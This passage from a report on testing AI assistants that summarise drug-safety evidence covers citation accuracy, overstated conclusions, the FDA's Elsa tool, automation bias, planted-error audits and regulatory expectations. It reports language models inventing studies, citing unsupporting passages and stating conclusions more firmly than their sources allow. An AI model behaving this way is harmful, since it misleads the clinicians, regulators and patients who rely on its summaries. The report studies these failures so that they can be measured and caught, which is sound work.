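| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 48% |

The true rates of support are probably somewhat higher than the measured rates, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and the LLM judge failed a claim whenever its support was uncertain.

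When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts they were cited for fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The cited pages were still on the right subject, so a reader glancing at them would not have noticed the decline. A deeper search may still find evidence that a shallow one misses, but it gives the reviewer more to check.

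#### Overstated conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity such as "75% of patients", moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a result into a recommendation. For example, a summary might turn "liver enzymes rose in 12 of 200 patients" into "medicine X raises liver enzymes", which drops the quantity and changes the tense.

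Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, while 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them did. When the prompt asked for accuracy, the number rose to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Some of the newer models did worse than the older ones, and the Claude models stayed closest to the originals. Not all of these summaries would mislead a physician, because a change of tense is sometimes harmless.

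The most recent measurement is from October 2026, in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026). The paper defines smoothing as drawing a firmer or broader conclusion than the cited documents allow. For each conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for qualifications and contrary evidence. An LLM judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more counted as materially misleading.

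On the largest of four sets of research questions, 27% of conclusions by GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These percentages are rough, because a human annotator who checked a sample of the conclusions that the judge had put at this level confirmed only 62% of them. The questions were not about drug safety, but smoothing was more pronounced when a question asked which of two options was better. Safety staff ask such questions too, for instance which of two medicines is less harmful to the liver.

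One likely reason for the smoothing is that the models opened few of the documents they cited (19% for GPT Luna 5.6 and 2% for Claude Sonnet 5) and otherwise relied on search results. An assistant that receives ten short passages has a similar problem, since the sentence that limits a finding may not be in any of them.

#### Omissions, and whether newer models are better

Omissions are harder to measure because someone first has to decide what a summary should contain. In the biomedical track described earlier, answers left out nearly two-thirds of the required points. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) examined 1,800 summaries that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and payers. Unsupported claims were the main failure in all three models, so a summary can both leave out a trial's limits and add something the trial never found.

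Newer and larger models seem to invent less. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that invented content was rare in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and more frequent in their smaller versions, but that the models still needed to get better at criticising methods and detecting contradictions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 beat the much smaller GPT-4o-mini by only 2% to 6% on abstracts of systematic reviews, and both models were weaker at detecting discrepancies and grading evidence. A company that upgrades its assistant should therefore expect fewer invented studies, but it has to test again for overstated conclusions and hidden disputes.

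### FDA's assistant Elsa

The FDA launched its own assistant, Elsa, in June 2025, and said that staff could use it to summarise adverse events for safety assessments and to compare labels. Later that month the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when the system forces it to cite documents. He then clarified that it could hallucinate when staff used it without a document library, according to RAPS's *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate* (2025). Even the narrower claim is too strong, because a model that is forced to cite a document can still misread or overstate what the document contains.

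On 23 July 2025, CNN published accounts by six unnamed current and former FDA officials. Three employees said that Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, had invented studies or misrepresented real ones (Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*). One told CNN, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Another complained of wasting time on the extra vigilance Elsa required, according to Futurism. The news outlet NOTUS separately reported citations of non-existent studies (EHN's *New AI tool at FDA faces trust issues and tech growing pains*).

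These accounts agree and describe a known weakness of language models. They don't include an error rate, because nobody reported how many answers staff had checked. It is also unclear from them whether Elsa was searching a document library when it invented the studies, and Walsh's claim depends on this.

FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, acknowledged to CNN that Elsa could hallucinate like any large language model, and said that its use was optional and that staff used it for organisation and efficiency (PharmExec's *Can AI Accelerate Clinical Review at FDA?* (2025)). However, the reports of particular incidents rest on anonymous accounts.

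Version 4.0 of Elsa followed on 6 May 2026. FDA announced that it had combined more than 40 sources of application and submission data into one platform, called HALO, and had begun connecting Elsa to it so that staff would no longer have to upload documents for each chat. The new version can also generate documents. Between the first and fourth versions, FDA replaced Anthropic's Claude with Google's Gemini as the underlying model, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026).

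FDA's announcement states that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation", but it doesn't explain how they do this or give an error rate. The law firm Hogan Lovells considers it still unclear to what extent the agency's AI tool, Elsa, may invent citations or misrepresent findings. The firm's *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026) also reports that the US health secretary told Congress in April that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools.

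Giving Elsa access to agency data should reduce one cause of fabrication, since staff complained in 2025 that it lacked the relevant documents. It may also make the remaining errors more convincing, because a false claim will come with a reference to a real agency file. Athni warns that errors in retrieval or synthesis could now spread through the review process, and that FDA could suddenly lose the staff who check for them, as its 2025 cuts showed.

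### Why reviewers miss the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. People follow incorrect advice, as when a physician cites an invented trial, and they miss problems the machine didn't flag, as when the physician never asks about hepatitis because the answer doesn't mention it.

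Fluent writing probably makes readers more likely to mistake a plausible answer for verified evidence. They are used to clear, well-organised paragraphs from careful colleagues, and may assume that any clear paragraph was written with care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the effect of fluent language plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

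The evidence on citations is better. Family doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking an answer's references gave them a sense of security, and one described judging answers by gut feeling. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how citations affect decisions. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions about skin disease. For each question, they then saw an assistant's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

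The assistant raised overall accuracy from 71% to 83%. In 48 decisions, however, the physician was initially right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the citations supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The groups are small and based on the physicians' own ratings, so a persuasive answer may have produced both the favourable rating and the change of mind. Chanda and colleagues rightly propose an experiment that varies the quality of the citations independently of whether the answer is correct.

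A paragraph that takes a minute to read can take an afternoon to trace back to its sources. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Rare errors give people little reason to keep checking. Suppose 5% of answers contain a critical error, and a physician thoroughly checks one answer in ten. The physician will find on average one such error per 200 answers, and may conclude long before then that checking is a waste of effort.

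*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment that shows how early success can build too much trust. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 images with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

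### Trials with clinicians

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning despite their training. Because the comparison group received correct suggestions, the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

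*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made them less accurate than they were without AI.

Explanations do little to stop users from taking a plausible answer for verified evidence. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study they cite, explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though some of the explanations contained errors.

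*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, however, reports a randomised trial in ordinary practice where some physicians received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. Their clinical notes were nearly indistinguishable from those of physicians without the chatbot, which suggests that they weren't simply copying it. But the analysis compared notes as a whole, and a physician who usually writes independently may still accept an occasional wrong statement. Testing for this requires giving physicians answers with known errors.

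### A test with planted errors

An evaluator can measure how many errors a department's own reviewers catch by planting some:

1. Take answers to past questions that have passed the claim-by-claim check.
2. Put one critical error into each of 30 answers. Errors that the assistant really made in earlier tests are best, because those a person makes up may be easier to spot. A second expert confirms that each one is wrong and that the collection contains the evidence to expose it.
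3. Mix these with enough clean answers to keep errors about as rare as in daily use. At one error in 20 answers, the test needs 600 answers, or 60 for each of ten reviewers.
4. Have the reviewers work with their usual tools and deadlines. They should know that such tests take place, but not when, or which answers contain errors.
5. Keep all the test answers out of real safety files, and show the reviewers what they missed.

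A department that doesn't have time to check 600 answers can use a smaller set with a higher proportion of errors. This will probably make reviewers more suspicious than usual, so the result will overstate how well they normally catch errors.

If they catch 21 of the 30 errors, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 83%. The number that get through is

missed errors = critical errors × (1 − detection rate)

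If 5 answers in 100 carry a critical error, reviewers will miss about 1.5 of them, though given the interval the figure could be from 0.8 to 2.4. A department that reviews 2,000 answers a year should expect about 30 undetected critical errors, with a range of 17 to 48. The range would be wider if one hurried reviewer accounted for most of the misses, or if the 5% was a rough estimate.

The evaluator also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects every answer catches every error. A reviewer who rejected 57 of the 570 clean answers would have a false-alarm rate of 10%, and each of those rejections would take up someone's time.

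The overall rate can hide a weakness, as in this invented result:

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Invented study | 4 of 4 |
| Citation that does not support the claim | 5 of 5 |
| Suspicion written as a finding | 4 of 5 |
| One case counted several times | 2 of 4 |
| Dispute written as a consensus | 1 of 4 |
| Failed search written as "no risk" | 3 of 4 |
| Earlier AI summary cited as a source | 2 of 4 |

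Each row has only four or five errors, too few to judge it on its own. Across all rows, the reviewers caught 13 of the 14 errors that the cited passage would expose, but only 8 of the other 16. If both groups of errors were equally easy to catch, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. These reviewers evidently open the references, so telling them to open references more often would achieve little. They need a reason to search for documents that the answer doesn't cite.

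For some questions, reviewers can also give their own answer before seeing the assistant's, as in the expert review. If a reviewer then accepts an error, the evaluator can tell whether they had missed the point from the start or given up a correct view. Chanda and colleagues recommend separately reporting the cases where the clinician and the system disagree, especially those where the system is wrong, because a rise in average accuracy can hide them.

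### Comparing the remedies

The times below assume an answer with 12 references and two minutes to read each passage.

| Remedy | Extra time per answer | Errors it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Opening every cited passage | 24 minutes | Those that only an uncited document would expose, such as a patient counted twice |
| Labelling unverified text | Seconds, plus any checking the label prompts | Those that the labelling software misses too |
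| Reading three contrary passages first | 6 minutes | Invented studies and bad citations on the other side |

For 100 answers a month, opening every passage takes 40 hours and reading the contrary passages takes 10.

Reviewers need to open the passages, but they may still miss a problem. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study could see the cited text, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and still often accepted a wrong answer that a citation seemed to support. Having reviewers quote the supporting words, as in the claim check, should help. The two-minute assumption may also be optimistic. The 16 questions in Chanda and colleagues' study took an estimated 20 to 30 minutes in total, but each had at most five passages. VeriFact's clinicians needed 7 minutes per statement, and at that rate an answer with 20 claims would take over two hours to check. A department that can't spare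 that time should at least open the passages behind every claim that could change a decision.

Reliability labels have the best trial evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six contained planted errors, a far higher rate than physicians would meet in practice. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

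The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. It also tested a warning about likely errors, whereas a label reading "nobody has checked this" would appear on every new answer, and staff might soon stop noticing it. A green light on a wrong answer could do the same harm as a supportive-looking citation. The plain label is still worth keeping on a saved summary until a named person has checked the text, because a colleague who retrieves the summary months later can see that it isn't verified evidence.

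The support for showing reviewers contrary evidence first is indirect. Singha Roy and colleagues gave two models the supporting and contrary evidence that their agents had collected, and asked them to revise their reports. The reports' scores on experts' criteria rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when the models revised without that evidence, but the study did not measure the effect on readers. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation, and reading contrary evidence first may work similarly. However, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also decided first, and many still deferred to a wrong answer. Contrary evidence should come first only on the reviewer's screen, because the finished document should still open with its conclusion.

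Another remedy is to split the answer into single claims, each linked to its source. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* found that this improved answers, particularly those of smaller models, and cites a randomised study in which the method also raised clinicians' trust. Greater trust is useful only if the claims are right, so a department that adopts this format should check that its reviewers still catch planted errors.

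Changing a model's input and instructions can remove some errors before a reviewer sees them. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models the full text of the documents and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for GPT Luna 5.6 and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. The reports became 30% to 40% longer, but the extra reading time is small compared with the time needed to check twice as many overstated conclusions by hand.

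A department can compare remedies by repeating the planted-error test with and without each one. Thirty errors are too few for this, because the department would need about 60 in each version of the test to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 90%.

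## Setting acceptance criteria and monitoring use

An evaluator may find that the assistant cites its sources well but leaves out a third of the contrary evidence and makes a critical error in one answer out of 300. Whoever decides what staff may use the assistant for needs a separate limit for each measure, because an average would let good citations offset a trial left out of an answer. If the assistant breaks any limit set for a use, it fails for that use.

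CIOMS recommends fixing the acceptance criteria before testing and taking human performance into account. If the criteria are set afterwards, people are tempted to choose ones that the assistant has already met. If physicians' own assessments cover 75% of the contrary evidence, a minimum of 95% could rule out an assistant that does better than they do. Physicians' coverage can be measured from the human-written answers in the expert review. An assistant that only matches the physicians may still not be good enough, because its blind spots affect the work of everyone who uses it rather than that of one physician.

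### Limits for three uses

Riskier uses need stricter acceptance criteria. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) rates risk on two scales. "Model influence" is how much weight the AI's output has relative to other evidence, and "decision consequence" is how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of FDA's examples, an AI model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose that might cause a life-threatening reaction, so the risk is high. In another, an AI system checks the fill volume of vials of an injectable medicine. A wrong volume would be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, which lowers the risk to medium.

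A question about liver failure therefore has the same consequence whether staff use the assistant to find documents or to write the answer, but the assistant's influence differs. A company might set the limits below and require testing to show, at 95% confidence, that the assistant meets each one.

| | Finding documents | Drafting a signal assessment | Answering a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff do with the output | Open the documents and write from those | Edit the draft, which a colleague then reviews | Check the text and send it |
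| Answers with a critical error | Under 5% | Under 2% | Under 1% |
| Source support | At least 80% | At least 90% | At least 95% |
| Contrary evidence | At least 90% of documents retrieved | At least 80% of required points covered | At least 90% of required points covered |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | No limit | At least 70% | At least 80% |

The retrieval limit for finding documents is high because a reader can correct a poor summary by opening the document, but only if it appears in the results. This use has no limit on reviewer detection because nobody is supposed to rely on the assistant's text. If staff start pasting its summaries into assessments, the drafting limits apply.

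Together, the limits on critical errors and reviewer detection cap how often a critical error goes out undetected. If an assistant only just meets both limits for answering regulators, 1% of its answers would contain a critical error and reviewers would miss 20% of those, so about one answer in 500 would go out with a critical error. For drafting, the figure is 2% × 30%, or about one in 170. A company that finds one in 170 too many can tighten either limit.

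Suppose the assistant makes one critical error in 300 answers and has 96% source support, with a lower confidence limit of 95%. It retrieves enough contrary documents to meet the limit but covers only 70% of the contrary points, and reviewers catch 52 of 60 planted errors. Under the separate limits, staff may use the assistant to find documents but not for drafting or for answering regulators. The average of the four percentages (99.7% of answers without a critical error, 96%, 70% and 87%) is 88%, which could be mistaken for a pass. The problem to fix is that the model receives the contrary evidence but leaves some of it out.

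FDA describes several options when a model falls short. For drafting, the company could reduce the assistant's influence by having a physician search separately for contrary evidence. It could also add other controls, test more rigorously, improve the system with more data, change the modelling approach, or narrow or reject the use. FDA's options do not include lowering the limit to 70% after seeing the result.

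### How many answers to test

If an assistant makes a critical error in a share *p* of its answers, the chance of seeing none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 5%, the chance of seeing none in 60 answers is just under 5%. Finding no critical errors in 60 answers is therefore still consistent with a true rate of about 5%, and finding none in 300 is consistent with about 1%.

One error doesn't have to mean failure if the test is larger. These are the numbers of answers needed to demonstrate each limit at 95% confidence:

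| Limit on critical errors | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The smallest test, which allows no critical errors in 299 answers, often rejects good assistants. An assistant that makes a critical error in only one answer out of 500 has a 55% chance of passing. If the company tests 473 answers and allows one error, the chance rises to 76%. The evaluator has to choose the number of answers and the number of errors allowed in advance, because adding answers until the error count looks acceptable makes an unsafe assistant more likely to pass.

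Repeated attempts have a similar effect. An assistant with a true error rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 60 answers, but a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with new questions. The record should therefore include every failed attempt.

Measuring how well reviewers detect errors also requires a fair number of planted errors. With 60 planted errors, reviewers have to catch 49 to demonstrate a detection rate of at least 70%, and 54 to demonstrate at least 80%.

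Source support looks easier to measure, because 60 answers with 20 claims each provide 1,200 claims. But claims in the same answer are not independent. If the assistant confuses two trials, several claims in that answer will be wrong together. The usual correction divides the number of claims by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of claims per answer and *ρ* is the correlation between claims in the same answer. With 20 claims and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 1,200 claims carry the information of about 414 independent ones.

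Correlation between claims can change the decision. Suppose that passages support 92% of the claims and the acceptance threshold is 90%. If all 1,200 claims were independent, the lower confidence limit would be 90.6% and the assistant would pass. If correlation makes them equivalent to only 414 independent claims, the lower limit falls to 89.5% and the assistant fails. FDA asks for confidence intervals on all performance estimates, and an interval that ignores the correlation will be too narrow.

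Checking more claims in the same 60 answers helps only a little, because at a correlation of 0.1 they can never be equivalent to more than 600 independent claims. Checking ten claims in each of 120 answers still takes 1,200 checks but is equivalent to about 632 independent claims. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, which a pilot should replace with an estimate. At 0.3, the original 1,200 claims would be equivalent to only about 179.

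### Comparing staff with and without the assistant

An assistant can meet every limit without improving anyone's work. The task-based test mentioned under expert review can show whether work improves. When a person is part of the process, FDA asks for evaluation of the human-AI team, not just the model.

Suppose 12 assessors each write 20 short signal assessments, ten with the assistant and ten without. Half of them use it for questions 1 to 10 and the other half for questions 11 to 20, so differences in skill and difficulty largely cancel out. A blinded panel scores the 120 texts of each kind. The results might look like this:

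| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text | 180 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Relevant documents found | 71% | 83% |
| Relevant documents found that count against a causal link | 70% | 62% |
| Final texts with a critical error | 6 of 120 | 9 of 120 |

The time recorded for each text has to include checking the assistant's sources. CIOMS warns that verifying or correcting a poor system's output can take more work than the system saves. In this invented trial, the assistant saves 70 minutes per text and finds more documents overall, but staff who use it find less of the contrary evidence, which a company would miss if it looked only at the first two rows.

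The difference in critical errors is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 4 percentage points in the share of faulty texts to an increase of about 9. The company would need roughly 900 texts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5%, and its assessors would need over 4,000 hours to review them. The planted-error test takes less assessor time because it doesn't depend on rare errors occurring naturally.

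CIOMS finds that experience with such studies is limited. This is partly because people differ and the experts already know about past signals. If the goal is for staff with the assistant to outperform unaided experts, the answer key is another problem, since unaided experts usually write it. One solution is to pool the documents each group found, as in the retrieval test. An assessor who used the assistant then gets credit for finding a relevant trial that is missing from the evidence file.

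### Monitoring after launch

Test results apply to one version of the assistant and one collection of documents, and both will change. CIOMS therefore recommends continued monitoring even for a system that outperformed people in testing.

#### Repeat runs

CIOMS treats the stability of repeated answers as a separate measure. Developers can sometimes force identical answers by fixing the random seed, but this doesn't make the system itself more stable, because a slightly reworded question could still produce a different answer.

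An evaluator might ask 30 questions ten times each and count how often the conclusion, the number of patients or the list of causes changes. If the assistant counts six patients instead of four in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the fault. If the correlation between runs of the same question is 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent answers, so they can't replace 300 different questions.

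#### A fixed set of questions

CIOMS suggests keeping known pairs of inputs and outputs and checking them whenever the system changes. The wording of a synthesis will vary, so the evaluator compares each new answer with the required points and wrong statements listed in the evidence file rather than with the old output.

Suppose the old version passes 88 of 100 questions and the new one passes 91. The new version may have corrected nine answers and introduced errors in six others. A difference of nine to six could easily be chance. The evaluator should read the six newly failed answers before approving the change, because one of them might now omit a death.

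When the model changes, the evaluator runs the fixed question set on the frozen collection, so that any difference in the answers can't be due to new documents. When the search index changes, the evaluator also needs to test on the current collection, with updated evidence files. A monthly run is also sensible, in case a supplier changes a hosted model without telling its customers. After a major change, the evaluator still needs a new sealed test, because developers will get to know the fixed questions.

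#### Sampled audits

Auditors take a random sample of the answers staff received, run the claim check on them, and search independently for missing evidence. CIOMS suggests checking a high proportion at first and gradually reducing it as confidence grows. It also warns that people are more likely to miss rare errors than common ones, so when a system makes few errors, the audit sample also needs planted ones.

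There is no agreed point at which to reduce the checks. Bryant (2026), in *Has AI Forever Changed Governance Around PV Technology Use?*, writes that companies could read the CIOMS report as allowing fewer manual reviews after 12 months of dependable results, but that nobody has formalised this. He manages AI platforms at ArisGlobal, a software supplier that benefits when customers trust such systems.

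The number of audited answers matters more than the number of months. A company that audits five answers a month and finds no critical errors in a year can rule out only critical-error rates above about 5%. With the same result at 25 answers a month, it can rule out rates above about 1%. Changing the model during the year restarts the count, because the earlier answers came from a different system.

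#### User reports

Users can report problems that no test anticipated, and CIOMS recommends making reporting easy and responding promptly. But these reports, like the informal checks in Use Case G, mostly concern visible errors, such as a dead link or the wrong medicine. If a company receives 30 reports about formatting in a month and none about missing evidence, it has still learned very little about the assistant's retrieval.

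A fall in the number of error reports from users could mean that the assistant has improved or that users have stopped checking its output. Reports are therefore good for discovering new types of error, but audits are better for estimating how common each type is.

#### When to suspend use

A company should decide in advance what will make it stop, because by the time something goes wrong, staff may depend on the tool. These triggers would be reasonable for drafting and for answering regulators:

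- A critical error reaches a signed assessment or a regulator.
- Auditors find two or more critical errors in a batch of 100 answers.
- A new version makes a critical error on a fixed question that the old version answered correctly.
- The supplier changes the model and the company has not yet rerun the fixed set.

The second trigger would suspend an assistant with a true critical-error rate of 3% in about 81% of batches. It would also suspend one with a rate of 0.5% in about 9% of batches, a trade-off for catching the assistant with the higher rate quickly.

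A company can suspend the assistant for one use and keep it for others, since an assistant that has misled a regulator may still be safe for finding documents. CIOMS also describes a milder response, having people review every output until performance is back within the limits, and a more drastic one, retiring the system if fixing it proves ineffective or too expensive. The company then has to trace the documents that used the faulty answers, so it needs to log which documents use the assistant's answers.

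CIOMS recommends a continuity plan for AI in critical processes. The plan is useless if nobody can still do the work by hand. This could happen, since CIOMS expects automation to make the workforce smaller and less experienced. Having staff answer some questions without the assistant each month would keep them in practice and provide a baseline for comparison.

### What regulators expect in late 2026

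Regulators broadly support this approach, but none of the main documents sets numerical limits for an assistant's answers. FDA has issued draft guidance and worked with EMA on ten joint principles, which EMA published in January 2026 as *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*. EMA had already given regulators' own staff advice in its *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024). In the UK, the MHRA published its 2030 Strategy on 14 October 2026.

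| Document | Status | Open-ended synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's draft guidance | Draft, not binding | No method for scoring a written answer |
| Joint principles of EMA and FDA | Not binding | Not addressed; no mention of language models |
| EMA's advice on language models | Advice to regulators | Covers summaries, but as advice to users |
| CIOMS report | Experts' views, not binding | Addressed, with methods of evaluation |
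| MHRA's 2030 Strategy | Plans | Any detailed guidance is still to come |

FDA points out that companies must comply with the law on safety surveillance and reporting whatever technology they use. If an assistant causes a company to miss a reportable case, the company is responsible.

#### FDA

FDA's framework has seven steps: define the question, define the AI's role, assess the risk, plan the tests, carry them out, document the results, and decide whether the model is adequate for that role. Its acceptance criteria get stricter as the risk rises. The steps suit an assistant well, but when the output is several paragraphs of text, the measures FDA lists, such as sensitivity and F1, have the weaknesses already described.

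It is also unclear which assistants the guidance covers. FDA includes AI that produces information to support decisions about a medicine's safety, and excludes AI that improves efficiency, for example by drafting a submission, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety. An assistant that corrects grammar is probably excluded, but one that chooses which liver cases appear in a signal assessment is much harder to exclude. FDA encourages companies to ask if they are unsure.

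Companies don't generally submit their pharmacovigilance procedures to FDA, but they have to produce them on request, for instance during an inspection. An inspector could therefore ask for the limits, the test results and any departures from the plan. FDA also runs an Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program for discussing AI in pharmacovigilance, but the program doesn't give compliance advice.

FDA hasn't said when it will finalise the guidance, which it still calls a draft on its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the departures of commissioner Marty Makary, chief AI officer Jeremy Walsh and another senior technology official have left the pace of FDA's AI plans uncertain. Tala Fakhouri, a contact for the draft guidance when FDA issued it, told Bilodeau that it was now unclear who was leading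 agency-wide efforts. In November, however, FDA (2026) said that a key priority was a regulatory framework for "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI.

#### Europe

The joint principles recommend testing the complete system, including how people interact with the AI, then monitoring it on a schedule and re-evaluating it periodically. They cover the period after a medicine's approval, so they are relevant to pharmacovigilance. The law firm McGuireWoods describes them as "not formal industry guidance" in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*.

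EMA's advice on language models applies more directly to an assistant. EMA advises regulators' staff to review all outputs, to check more carefully when more is at stake, and to ask for exact quotations that they can find in the source. It also suggests asking the model to confirm its own answer, but this is a weak check because LLM judges have been found to favour their own outputs. EMA calls validation of these models "challenging" and doesn't explain how to do it. For companies, EMA has a separate paper on AI, adopted in September 2024, according to its page *Artificial intelligence*.

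The EU's AI Act is binding, but the law firm Simmons & Simmons expects most uses of AI with medicines to fall outside the Act's high-risk requirements, according to *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026). CIOMS advises companies to assess each system individually, with legal advice where appropriate. The Act's requirement that staff understand the AI they use took effect in 2025.

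EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) describes plans for a coordinated roadmap of future AI guidance. It also reports that companies are using or exploring generative AI to draft submissions and answer queries, so some may be adopting the riskiest of the three uses before regulators have explained how to test it.

#### The UK

The MHRA plans to use AI to identify possible safety problems earlier, according to Marshall's *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information* (2026). In 2027, it will publish an action plan on AI in medicines development, according to pharmaphorum's *MHRA lays out its thinking on AI and medicines regulation* (2026). For pharmacovigilance, it prefers a global framework to separate UK guidance, according to Pink Sheet's *MHRA Backs Global AI Framework For Pharmacovigilance Over UK-Specific Guidance*.

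In *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses*, the MHRA says it has identified AI-generated material in information that compliance teams received from companies about inspections. A company that uses an assistant for inspection responses should be able to show the inspector which person checked each claim and against which document.
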